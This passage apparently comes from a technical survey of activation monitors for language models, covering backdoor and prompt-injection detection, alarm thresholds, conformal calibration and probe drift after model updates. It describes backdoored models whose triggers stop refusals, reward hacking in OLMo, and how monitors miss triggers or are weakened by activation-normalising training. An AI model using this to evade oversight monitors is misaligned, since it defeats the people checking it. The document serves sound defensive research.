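The OLMo model had learned to reward hack in coding tasks, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. Prompts that disclosed how an automatic grader worked ranked first among the 518 groups. But that was the only relevant group, and almost all of the model's later training had involved graded tasks, so the difference may reflect that training in general rather than a tendency to cheat.

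The results for censorship were weak. Politically sensitive topics about China stood out in Qwen2.5 but hardly at all in DeepSeek. The researchers don't claim that anyone installed the behaviour deliberately, because the comparison can only show that later training changed how the model handles these topics.

### From auditing a model to monitoring its traffic

Near misses that score highly help an auditor because they point toward the trigger, but they are false alarms for a monitor that checks live traffic. In eight of the twelve models, near misses scored on average more than 1.645 standard deviations above harmless prompts, which is the researchers' threshold for the top 5%. A Harry Potter fan asking an ordinary question could set off an alarm even though the model answers normally.

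A higher threshold would often solve this, since prompts with the trigger usually scored far above the near misses. But an operator who doesn't know the trigger can't tell where near misses end and real triggers begin.

A live monitor also scores one prompt at a time, and single prompts vary more than averages of ten. If all the variation were between individual prompts, single scores would have a spread √10 ≈ 3.2 times as large. The Harry Potter group's z-score of 6.1 would shrink to 1.9 for a typical prompt in the group.

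Live monitoring is easier than auditing when a backdoor responds only to an arbitrary string of characters. An auditor can't approach such a string by exploring related topics, because it has none. A live monitor doesn't need to guess the string, because it appears in the prompt when an attacker uses it. For two models with such triggers, the z-scores with the trigger were 65 and 95.

The choice of anchor affects how strongly the trigger stands out. Using a Llama model as the anchor for two Qwen backdoors lowered the trigger's z-score from about 8 to about 4 for one and from about 10 to about 3 for the other. Llama and Qwen activations have different lengths, so comparing them required an added layer to translate between them, and only one depth could be matched.

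Training a model to keep its activations normal can weaken checks like these, but it also made the one backdoor that the researchers tested this way much less reliable.

The method also needs more compute and memory than TaskTracker. Each suspect needs its own reference model. The experiments took only tens of GPU-hours in total, but every suspect had just 7 to 9 billion parameters. In live use, the reference also has to process every prompt. If it is as large as the suspect, this doubles the compute for processing prompts and the memory for model weights, though the reference doesn't have to generate replies.

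### Why safety training can look like a backdoor

It would be much cheaper to skip the training and compare a finetuned model directly with the base model it came from. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, tested this as a baseline for their own method. The score is the length of the difference between the two models' activations at the middle layer, just before the reply begins:

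score(x) = ‖h_finetuned(x) − h_base(x)‖

They computed the score for 5,000 ordinary WildChat prompts and set the threshold just above the 98th percentile, so about 2% of ordinary prompts would raise an alarm. Then they tested five models that refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger.

| Model | Harmful requests with the trigger: flagged | Harmful requests without the trigger: flagged |
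|---|---|---|
| Trojan 1 | 97.4% | 39.0% |
| Trojan 2 | 96.5% | 84.7% |
| Trojan 3 | 11.5% | 71.6% |
| Trojan 4 | 51.8% | 73.5% |
| Trojan 5 | 19.8% | 69.7% |

In three of the five models, the monitor flagged requests without the trigger more often than requests with it. Zhong and Raghunathan's explanation is that finetuning had taught the models both to refuse harmful requests and to respond to the trigger. Learning either behavior moves the activations away from those of the base model, and we can't tell from the length of the difference which behavior caused it.

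Suppose that refusing moves the activation by 4 units in one direction, the backdoor moves it by 3 units in another, and the alarm threshold is 3.5. A harmful request without the trigger scores 4 and raises an alarm, although the model correctly refuses. Adding the trigger stops the refusal, which leaves only the backdoor's 3 units, so the monitor misses the attack.

Checking each direction separately avoids this problem. Zhong and Raghunathan's own method finds the main directions in which finetuning changed the model's weights, and flags a prompt when its activations leave the normal range along any of them. In these five models, it caught 98.7% to 100% of prompts with the trigger, at a false-positive rate below 2%.

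Activation matching appears to help too. Trojans 3 and 5 had z-scores of 65 and 95 with the trigger, compared with 8 and 6 for near misses. The studies used different prompts, and the anchor for these two models had received its own safety training, which may explain part of the improvement. But 6 to 8 standard deviations would still exceed most thresholds, so harmful requests that the model correctly refuses would raise alarms. An operator could find these alarms useful, but they are not evidence of a backdoor.

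### Rewording the input

The third kind of counterpart is a reworded version of the same input. Rewording should prevent a backdoor that responds to an exact phrase from activating, but it should hardly affect a normal reply.

Johnston and colleagues tested a related detector on quirky models. It asked each question again, preceded by a suggested answer in the form "One answer is no", and measured how much the model's answer changed. On Mistral 7B, its mean AUROC was 0.506, which is no better than guessing, while the plain Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.816. Even on arithmetic, where other detectors were nearly perfect, this detector scored only 0.54 on addition, 0.58 on multiplication and 0.59 on modular addition.

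The likely reason is that the models' wrong answers were stable. The repeated question still contained the Bob-like name, so the model applied the same faulty rule and gave the same wrong answer. A detector that relies on unstable answers can catch a model that is guessing, but not one that is consistently wrong.

This detector compared answers, so the result doesn't settle whether comparing activations would work better. An activation version would compute

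Δ = activation(original) − activation(rewording)

at a token that both versions share, such as the marker that opens the model's reply. But it would have the same blind spot whenever the rewording keeps whatever causes the anomaly. An obsession with Harry Potter survives a paraphrase, and so does an instruction to send passwords to a stranger.

Rewording also takes a lot of computation. Another model has to write the new version, which takes much longer than reading it, and the monitored model then has to read it. One rewording may be unusual by chance, so an operator might want to average several, but each additional one helps less. If the versions vary independently, using four rewordings instead of one reduces the variance of the difference by only 38% and takes four times as much computation.

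### Normal differences need a baseline too

A paired score doesn't reveal by itself how large a difference is abnormal, so the monitor still needs a reference set of normal differences.

These differences vary so much between models that a threshold from one pair of models won't work for another. In the activation-matching experiments, the average angle score across the 518 groups was about 0.0017 for the Harry Potter model and 0.025 for Trojan 3, about 15 times as high.

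They also vary between tasks. A second version of TaskTracker uses a small network to turn each activation into a shorter vector, then measures the distance between the vectors before and after the outside text. On Mixtral 8x7B, the distances were:

| Outside text | Mean distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean passages | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Passages with an injected task | 1.57 | 0.16 |
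| Harmless chats to summarise | 1.15 | 0.31 |
| The same chats, with a strong warning to ignore instructions in them | 0.54 | 0.20 |

The chats scored highly because they are full of instructions that their original users gave to ChatGPT. If the distances follow normal distributions, the threshold that flags 1% of clean passages is 0.55 + 2.326 × 0.19 = 0.99, and it would also flag 70% of the harmless chats.

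An operator could instead fit the threshold to the chats, raising it to 1.87, but the monitor would then catch only about 3% of injected tasks that score like the ones in the table. The warning works better here because it lowers the chats' scores to the level of clean passages, so the original threshold flags only about 1% of the chats. Where no such fix exists, the operator needs a separate reference set of differences for each task.

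## Setting alarm thresholds for one baseline or several

The detection rates in the worked example are for a threshold that flags exactly 1% of normal sessions. In practice, an operator has to decide what counts as one alarm, then estimate that threshold from a limited number of normal examples.

### What counts as one alarm

A monitor may score every token, reply or tool call, but a single false alarm is enough to interrupt a whole session. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, works out how quickly false alarms add up. If a normal session contains n scores, each with a false-positive rate of p, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 5%:

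| Scores per session | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sessions with a false alarm | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

Errors within a session are rarely independent. If each of ten scores has a 5% false alarm rate, the share of normal sessions with a false alarm can range from 5%, when the same harmless oddity sets off all ten scores, to 50%, when no two false alarms fall in the same session. An operator therefore can't work out the rate per session from the rate per score alone. The simplest solution is to take the highest score in each normal session and set the threshold from those maxima.

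Alfano and colleagues set their threshold on whole conversations for this reason. At their 5% setting, the monitor flagged only 0.80% of the chunks in harmless test conversations, but 5.44% of the conversations. The test conversations averaged about 19 scored chunks. If the harmless ones did too, independent errors would have affected about 14% of them, so the false alarms probably clustered in a few conversations. A builder who assumed independence would have set the threshold too high and missed more misuse.

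If an alarm suspends an account, the account is the right unit for measuring false alarms. If each normal session has a 1% chance of a false alarm and sessions are independent, a user with 20 normal sessions a week has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm each week.

### How many normal examples a threshold needs

Suppose an operator wants to flag at most a share α of normal units. Let t be the unknown score that exactly this share of normal units exceeds. The operator collects m independent normal units and uses the highest of their scores as the threshold. This threshold is too low only if all m scores lie below t, and each one does so with probability 1 − α:

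P(threshold too low) = (1 − α)ᵐ

Requiring this risk to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

*Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) states this minimum for classifiers in general. With δ = 0.05, the operator can be 95% confident that the true false-positive rate is within the target:

| Target false-positive rate | Independent normal units needed |
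|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The 120 people that medical laboratories recruit would be just enough to certify a limit that 2.5% of healthy people exceed, which takes 119.

With more units, the operator can use a lower score than the highest. The r-th highest score is too low if fewer than r of the m scores exceed t, so the operator picks the largest r for which

Σ C(m, j) × αʲ × (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ ≤ δ, summed from j = 0 to r − 1

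*Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the same rule as an algorithm. With 100 normal units and a target false-positive rate of 5%, it sets the threshold at the second-highest score. An operator who took the top 5% of scores would use the fifth-highest, and could be 95% confident only that the false-positive rate was below 8.9%.

This caution lowers the detection rate. In the worked example, the highest of 299 normal sessions typically lies about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, so a monitor with a per-user baseline would detect about 55% of anomalies instead of 75%.

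Few users have enough sessions to set a threshold of their own. A user with one session every working day needs about 12 weeks to reach 59 sessions, more than a year to reach 299, and over 11 years to reach 2,995. These figures are optimistic because consecutive sessions often belong to the same project, so the sessions aren't independent.

### One threshold for all users

An operator can compare each user's scores with their own average but set a single threshold for everyone. The monitor subtracts the user's average from their latest score, and the operator pools these differences, called residuals, across users.

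The average must not include the session under test. Suppose every user has three sessions, and the operator subtracts the average of all three from each. Each session pulls the average toward itself, so the residuals have a standard deviation of √(1 − 1/3) = 0.82 times the true one. A new session's deviation from that average has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1/3) = 1.15 times the true one. A threshold meant to flag 1% of normal sessions would then flag 5%. The operator should instead compare each session with the n sessions before it and rescale:

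residual = (score − average of n earlier sessions) / √(1 + 1/n)

If the monitor shrinks users' averages toward the task's average, the residuals have to be calculated from the shrunken averages, with a matching scale factor. Residuals from the same user aren't fully independent, so a cautious operator would use only one from each user to certify the threshold. A service with 2,995 users could then certify a rate of 0.1%, even if no user had more than a few sessions.

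That rate is an average over users. It holds for each user only if everyone's scores fluctuate equally around their own average. Say half the users have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, and an anomaly adds 3. A pooled threshold with a 1% false-positive rate is 3.08:

| Users | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Detection rate with their own 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady (0.5) | almost 0% | 44% | nearly 100% |
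| Variable (1.5) | 2% | 48% | 37% |

The steady users get almost no false alarms, but the monitor misses more than half of the anomalies in their sessions.

Comparing the groups' averages doesn't show whether some groups loosen a shared threshold for another, because the threshold depends on the extremes. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a shared threshold for four language models, set at the tenth percentile of the probabilities they gave to correct answers. For three of the models, 12 to 21% of these probabilities were below 0.001, compared with 1.7% for Llama, the fourth. Those three made the shared threshold much looser than Llama's own threshold would have been.

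A possible compromise is to sort users into a few classes by how much their earlier scores varied and set one threshold for each class. An operator would need enough history on each user to sort them reliably.

### When dimensions outnumber examples

A monitor that uses a Mahalanobis distance also needs normal examples to estimate its covariance matrix. A set of n examples varies in at most n − 1 directions, just as two points always lie on a line and three on a plane. In every other direction the estimated variance is zero, so computing the distance would mean dividing by zero. With 200 examples of 4,096 numbers each, this happens in at least 3,897 directions.

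Some programs handle a singular covariance matrix with a pseudoinverse, which ignores the directions with zero variance. An anomaly that moves the activation only in those directions then adds nothing to the distance.

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much detection suffers when the covariance matrix is estimated from few examples. They trained the language model RoBERTa to sort chatbot requests, with five examples per category, and used its 768-dimensional activations to detect requests that fitted no category. The AUROC was 0.85 when they estimated the covariance matrix from the 60 training examples. Estimating it from about 30,000 examples raised the AUROC to 0.99, even though the model was still trained on only five per category. Most of the improvement came with the first 400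 examples.

An operator rarely has 30,000 spare examples of one task, so the tests also covered two methods meant to work with fewer: a diagonal covariance matrix, and shrinkage with a weight of 0.1 on the simpler matrix. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Dataset | Examples | Full covariance | Diagonal | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, broad categories | 15 | 0.714 | 0.948 | 0.949 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.902 |
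| ROSTD | 60 | 0.851 | 0.939 | 0.944 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.948 |

Both remedies did far better than the full matrix when examples were scarce, and the differences between them were tiny. Shrinkage is the safer default because it keeps some information about which coordinates vary together. The Ledoit–Wolf formula calculates the weight from the normal examples alone, so the operator needs no anomalies to choose it. It gave AUROCs within 0.001 of those for the fixed weight. *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices* (2012) describes a more flexible version that can improve on a single weight.

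Another approach is to measure fewer dimensions. With 20 directions, the covariance matrix has only 210 distinct entries, but the directions are hard to choose. The usual method keeps the directions in which normal activations vary most. This discards the low-variance directions, where *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* locates the clearest signs of misbehaviour. Some anomalies do lie in high-variance directions, and *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines this case. A shift of 3 in a direction with a standard deviation of 10 adds almost nothing to a Mahalanobis distance, and shrinkage barely changes this.

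With either method, the threshold should be set on held-out examples. The *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* monitor, which partly reused its clean examples, exceeded its 10% target false-alarm rate for backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injections. With 200 examples, chance alone would usually put the true rate between 6% and 14%, and would put it below 10% about as often as above. Since the monitor overshot in all three cases, the reuse is probably part of the cause.

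### Gao's audit of four monitoring tasks

Gao tested whether activation monitors with good AUROCs also work as alarms. The audit covers four tasks:

- **High-stakes inputs:** recognise requests where a lot is at stake.
- **Refusals:** predict whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request before it starts to answer.
- **AgentDojo:** predict whether an agent that has just read a planted instruction will carry it out.
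- **ST-WebAgentBench:** predict whether an agent using business software in a browser will fail its task.

The monitors are supervised probes, but like anomaly detectors, they need thresholds. Gao set thresholds for 5% and 10% with the certification rule above, then applied them unchanged to the test data. The table gives results for monitors that read only activations.

| Task | Normal units for the threshold | AUROC | 5% setting: false alarms | 5% setting: detected | 10% setting: false alarms | 10% setting: detected |
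|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8% | 71.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| AgentDojo, last token | 100 | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, average over tokens | 100 | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

The AgentDojo monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 detected none of 38 cases at the 5% false-positive setting. The gap between these results is partly due to the AUROC ranking single attempts, while the false-positive rate counts cases, each of which the agent attempted ten times. A case counts as a false positive if any of its safe attempts raises an alarm. To avoid this, the threshold had to exceed the highest of up to ten normal scores. With 38 cases, the true detection rate could also be as high as 9%. Gao had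 set a minimum of 40 cases in advance and labels the test as having insufficient support.

The other AgentDojo monitor had the opposite problem at the 10% setting, raising false alarms on 14 of 75 cases (18.7%). A monitor that read only text and one that combined text and activations each had a false alarm rate of 20%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been only 0.2%. The test tasks evidently differed from the calibration tasks, so collecting more of the same calibration data would not have helped.

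ST-WebAgentBench had 23 normal units, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% threshold, so Gao's rule sets no threshold and raises no alarms. Reporting this as a false-positive rate of zero would be misleading, because a monitor that is switched off has the same rate.

The alarms on AgentDojo also clustered in tasks that used the messaging program Slack. At the 5% setting, every detection and both of the text monitor's false alarms were in these tasks. That monitor's false-positive rate was 14.3% on Slack tasks but 2.7% overall.

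The results depended heavily on the alarm unit. When Gao used one attempt per case, the text monitor's detection rate at the 10% setting ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on which of the ten attempts was used. An operator therefore can't take a threshold set for agents that retry their tasks and apply it to agents that don't.

Four tasks are too few to show how often activation monitors fail, and Gao doesn't argue that they generally do. On high-stakes inputs, adding activations to a simple text monitor raised detection at the 5% setting from 38% to 64%. The audit is stronger evidence that AUROC is a poor basis for choosing a monitor. In one exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a monitor for low false-positive rates. This lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it raised detection from 78% to 81% and reduced false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% setting reduced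 detection from 72% to 57%.

### Thresholds from the wrong traffic

Calibrating on prompts that are tidier than real ones causes the same kind of mismatch. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested five jailbreak detectors on four models. Four of the detectors use a model's internal signals and one uses perplexity. They set thresholds to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a set of carefully written instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged 12 to 27% of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 detector-model combinations flagged more than 5% of prompts.

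The false alarms arose mainly because real users' prompts scored higher than Dolly's. Sample size mattered less, since thresholds set from equally few ToxicChat prompts gave fewer false alarms. Recalibrating on real traffic brought the false-positive rate close to 5%, but the detectors then missed many attacks. On Llama-3, MTK detected only 0.2% of attacks that add a specially chosen suffix to a request, despite an AUROC of 0.918 on them.

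On Llama-2, the same detector caught 11% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, because the attacks' scores were bunched just below the stricter threshold. A small error in the threshold can therefore greatly change the detection rate, so operators who have examples of known attacks should check detection at several nearby thresholds for each type of attack.

### A false-positive rate for each group

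A threshold can meet its target on average and still flag harmless conversations from some sources more often than others. At the 5% setting, Alfano and colleagues' monitor flagged 2.5% of harmless conversations from their own simulated attacks, 6.9% from real deployments and 19.3% from one outside supplier, though the last figure is very uncertain. It flagged 0.6% of a separate set of ordinary coding sessions.

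Conformal calibration offers a way to control the rate without assuming that scores follow a normal distribution. The monitor compares a new score with n scores from held-out normal examples and computes

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

The monitor raises an alarm if p is at most α. For example, if exactly one of 199 held-out scores is at least as high as the new one, p = 2/200 = 1%. If the new example is normal and comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 200, so p will be 1% or less at most 1% of the time.

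With n calibration examples, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), so an alarm at the 1% level requires only 99 examples, compared with 299 for a certified threshold. The conformal guarantee is weaker because it averages over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this average gives little assurance to an operator who has only one set. With 100 calibration examples and a 10% target, about one operator in 18 would have an actual false-positive rate above 15%.

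Conformal calibration also can't make scores better at separating anomalous inputs from normal ones. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applied it to emails that Claude Sonnet 4 had scored. The false-positive rate fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, but recall fell too, from 93.8% to 87.5%.

The operator can control the false-alarm rate within each group by computing p only from held-out examples of that group. *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning* (2023) credits this method to Vovk, and *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats it as a special case of a more general one. For a score along a single direction, the method has the same effect as a per-task baseline, because subtracting a task's average from the score is equivalent to adding it to the threshold. With a Mahalanobis distance, separate thresholds would even out the false alarms but would not change which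 directions the monitor is sensitive to.

Each group needs its own calibration examples. With certified thresholds, the risk that at least one fails also grows with the number of groups, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) notes for groups in general. If an operator certifies 20 tasks separately at 95% confidence, there is up to a 64% chance that at least one exceeds its target false-alarm rate, assuming independence. Dividing δ by 20 brings that chance down to at most 5%, but certifying a 1% false-alarm rate then takes 597 examples per task instead of 299.

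A Swahili coding session belongs to both a language group and a task group. The operator could raise an alarm only when the session's score exceeds both groups' thresholds, which keeps each group's false-positive rate within the target but lowers detection. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) describes a less conservative method that works for any finite list of groups. No method can give a useful guarantee for every conceivable subgroup from a finite sample, as *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) explains, so the operator has to choose which groups matter and merge those with too few examples.

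### Combining four baselines

Suppose an operator runs all four baselines from the worked example, each with a false-positive rate of 1%. If any one of them can raise an alarm, the overall rate is between 1% and 4%, or 3.9% if the errors are independent. To keep the overall rate at or below 1%, the operator can set each baseline's rate to 0.25%. This raises each threshold from 2.33 to 2.81 standard deviations. The per-user detection rate falls from 75% to 58% and the per-input rate from 97% to 92%.

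Raising an alarm only when all four baselines indicate an anomaly makes both false alarms and detections rarer. If an anomaly is undetectable against even one of them, it will almost never raise an alarm. The table compares the rules for the worked example, assuming that the per-input counterpart lacks the anomaly in the first row and shares it in the other two.

| Sessions that contain the shift | Any alarm counts, 0.25% each | All must agree, 1% each |
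|---|---|---|
| One session | 92% or more | 14% or less |
| Every session of one user | 25% or more | 1% or less |
| Every session on one task | 6% or more | 1% or less |

Looser thresholds don't fix the second rule. If the four scores were independent, each baseline could flag 32% of normal sessions and all four would still flag the same session only 1% of the time. But the per-user and per-input baselines would also each flag only 32% of the sessions of a user who always misbehaves, and the rule would detect about 7% of that user's sessions.

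In Tehabsim and colleagues' results for Llama-3 at a 1% setting, none of the four internal detectors caught any of the suffix attacks, while perplexity caught all of them. A rule that required the detectors to agree would have missed every one. But perplexity caught an average of only 16% of attacks across all twelve attack families, so it couldn't have replaced the other detectors.

Dividing the 1% equally is simple but wasteful, because the baselines' errors overlap. Alfano and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem, with separate thresholds for users' requests and the model's replies. An operator could extend their solution to four baselines:

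1. Find the threshold that gives each baseline the same false-positive rate on its own, and subtract it from that baseline's scores.
2. Take the largest of the four results for each normal session in a held-out set.
3. Choose the cut-off that 1% of these maxima exceed.

The scores first need a common scale, such as standard deviations. An operator can also favour one baseline by giving it a lower threshold in the first step. This makes sense when that baseline detects anomalies the others miss, even if its detection rate is low. For instance, the population-wide baseline is the only one of the four that still responds when every session on a task is anomalous and the per-input counterpart shares the fault.

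Adding the scores can reveal an anomaly that scores only slightly high on every baseline. But a very low score on one baseline can cancel a high score on another, as it did in Feng and colleagues' combined monitor. Fisher's method avoids most of this cancellation by adding −2 ln p for each baseline, which is never negative. Its standard cut-off assumes independent p-values, but all four baselines score the same activation. Even the mild dependence from shared calibration data can raise the false-positive rate. Bates and colleagues calculate that a nominal 5% rate becomes 20.5% when Fisher's method tests a large batch three times the size of its calibration set. The operator should therefore set the cut-off for the sum on held-out normal sessions too.

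### Alarms on a large service

When anomalies are rare, most alarms are false even at a low false-positive rate. If a share π of sessions is anomalous, the share of alarms that are real is

π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

Take a service with a million sessions a day, of which 100 contain the anomaly from the worked example:

| Baseline | False-positive rate | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
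|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-user | 1% | 75 | 9,999 | 0.7% |
| Per-user | 0.1% | 46 | 1,000 | 4% |
| Per-user | 0.01% | 24 | 100 | 19% |
| Per-input | 1% | 97 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Per-input | 0.1% | 88 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Per-input | 0.01% | 70 | 100 | 41% |

If four baselines each have a 1% false alarm rate and any of them can trigger an alarm, there could be almost 40,000 false alarms a day. A rate of 0.01% looks more practical, but certifying it takes nearly 30,000 independent normal units, and an anomaly that moves activations less than this one does would rarely reach the threshold.

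The usual way to reduce false alarms is to add a second stage that checks each alarm. Alfano and colleagues note that developers often pair an activation monitor, which takes little compute, with a more accurate language-model classifier. Suppose the classifier rejects 99% of the per-user monitor's false alarms at the 1% setting and confirms 90% of the real anomalies it flags. About 67 anomalies and 100 false alarms would remain each day. Tightening the monitor's threshold to 0.01% instead would leave the same number of false alarms but catch only 24 anomalies.

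The real gain will probably be smaller, because a normal session that triggers the first monitor may also trigger the second. And since both stages have to flag a session to raise an alarm, the second can discard anomalies that only activations reveal. For example, a text classifier may clear a correct-looking reply that the model produced for an abnormal reason. An operator can check for this by having people review a random sample of the alarms that the second stage dismissed.

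## Keeping a baseline valid as models and traffic change

A baseline can stop describing normal activations because the model or the traffic changes. To tell these apart, an operator can regularly rerun a fixed set of harmless prompts. If their scores change, the model or the software running it has changed. If only the live scores change, the traffic has changed. A baseline can also be wrong from the start because the reference set contains the anomaly. This may not shift either set of scores, so the operator has to check the reference set itself.

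### How model updates affect probes

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, froze the probes, and tested them again after updating the models. Some updates quantized the model, which stores its weights less precisely to save memory. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of corrections to the existing weights, or with QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop.

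| Update | Tests | Large drops | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, corrections kept separate | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, corrections merged into the weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The 1,680 fine-tuning tests come from only eight training runs, because Duan tested each resulting model with four monitors, six layers and five versions of every probe. The contrast with quantization is clear, but the exact percentages could easily differ for other fine-tunes.

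Probes for personal information had large drops in 57% of all tests, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes requests and 8% for refusals. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to refuse, yet the refusal probes were the most stable. An operator therefore can't judge whether a monitor is at risk just from what the update was meant to change.

In 42 of the tests, Duan trained a new probe on the updated model. The new probe typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC, so most of the information was still in the model but had moved.

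### A threshold can fail while AUROC holds

AUROC can also barely change when an update damages a monitor. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) froze a probe and a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts. When they replaced the base version of Mistral 7B with its chat version, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.006.

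The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests, which were mostly of updates from a base model to its chat version. In nine other tests, mostly of updates between chat versions or training stages, the rate doubled in two and fell by more than half in one, where detection of harmful prompts also fell from 74% to 37%. None of the 18 probes needed attention by Duan's criteria.

The mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores explain most of these changes. If the update changes them to μ₁ and σ₁, and T is the old threshold, the new false-positive rate is roughly

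1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)

If the spread of benign scores stays the same, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 15%. AUROC doesn't change if the scores of harmful prompts shift by the same amount.

An operator can calculate this from stored harmless prompts without new labels. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, the calculation flagged 92% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a check based on AUROC. It cleared 90% of the other cases. Setting a new threshold on the stored prompts brought the false-positive rate back to its target.

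### Realignment without labels

A new threshold doesn't help if the update has moved the signal away from the probe's direction. Duan's remedy is to translate the new model's activations into the old model's coordinates:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through both models.
2. Fit a matrix A that turns each new activation into an approximation of the old one.
3. For each new input, apply the old probe to A × activation.

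Least squares is a natural way to fit A, which maps the new model's activations h_new(x) to the old model's activations h_old(x). It minimises Σ‖A × h_new(x) − h_old(x)‖² over the prompts x.

Duan tested realignment in 216 cases. The probe didn't need repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. Recovering half of the lost AUROC counted as a repair, which is a lenient criterion, but the actual recoveries were much better. AUROC for personal information, which had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Matching prompts at random between the two models made performance worse, so the repair depends on matching them correctly.

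Realigning activations doesn't reliably make the old threshold valid again. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map in 27 settings each. The false-positive rate was off its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 settings with one kind and in 13 with the other. An operator who realigns activations should set a new threshold afterwards.

### What this implies for a stored mean and covariance

All of these probes are supervised, and each reads a single direction. A Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction, so it should be more fragile. Suppose an update shifts normal activations slightly along each of 4,096 independent directions, and the monitor keeps its old baseline and 1% threshold:

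| Shift in each direction, in standard deviations | False positives, one direction | False positives, Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 1.7% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 2.1% | 94% |

Shifts of this size do occur. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B for 400 steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the average activation for harmless prompts moved by about 0.25 standard deviations per coordinate. Almost none of this shift was along the probe's direction, and the probe's false-positive rate was off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. Real coordinates are correlated, so the table can't give the exact damage to a Mahalanobis baseline, but it shows why a stable probe is poor evidence that the baseline is still valid.

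Fine-tuning also shifts activations on traffic unrelated to the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after training on narrow subjects such as cake baking. Even on random web text, the average difference in activations at the first five tokens revealed the subject. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the effect.

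The best repair is to run the original reference prompts through the new model and refit everything. If the operator no longer has the text, they can transform the stored statistics. When new activations equal A × old + b, the baseline becomes

μ_new = Aμ + b

S_new = A S Aᵀ

If this relation is exact and A has an inverse, every Mahalanobis distance stays the same. *WiMoT* (Yang, Cao and Chen, 2026) uses the rule in a system that recognises human activity from Wi-Fi signals, and makes it exact by allowing only updates of this form. Leaving the old statistics unchanged lowered accuracy by 3 to 31 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

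Fine-tuning a language model doesn't follow such a simple rule, so the operator has to estimate A and b, and the estimate leaves some variation unexplained. If the estimate explains 90% of the variance in every direction, the transformed covariance is 10% too small and squared distances are 11% too large. With 4,096 dimensions, almost every normal input would then exceed a threshold meant to flag 1% of them. The operator can correct this by adding the covariance of the unexplained part to S_new.

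Rypeść, Trzciński and colleagues (*Task-recency bias strikes back*, 2024) avoided the linear assumption in image models. They drew artificial examples from each stored distribution, passed them through a small network trained to imitate the update, and calculated a new mean and covariance. They found that updating only the means was not enough. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (*Navigating Semantic Drift in Task-Agnostic Class-Incremental Learning*, 2025) also found that LoRA training changed both the means and the covariances.

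The linear rule is especially useful for per-user baselines, since the operator may have deleted the conversations behind them. The operator can estimate A and b from public prompts and apply them to every stored average. When a per-input baseline subtracts a prefix's activations, the subtraction cancels a constant shift b but not other changes. A reference model trained to imitate the old model must be retrained.

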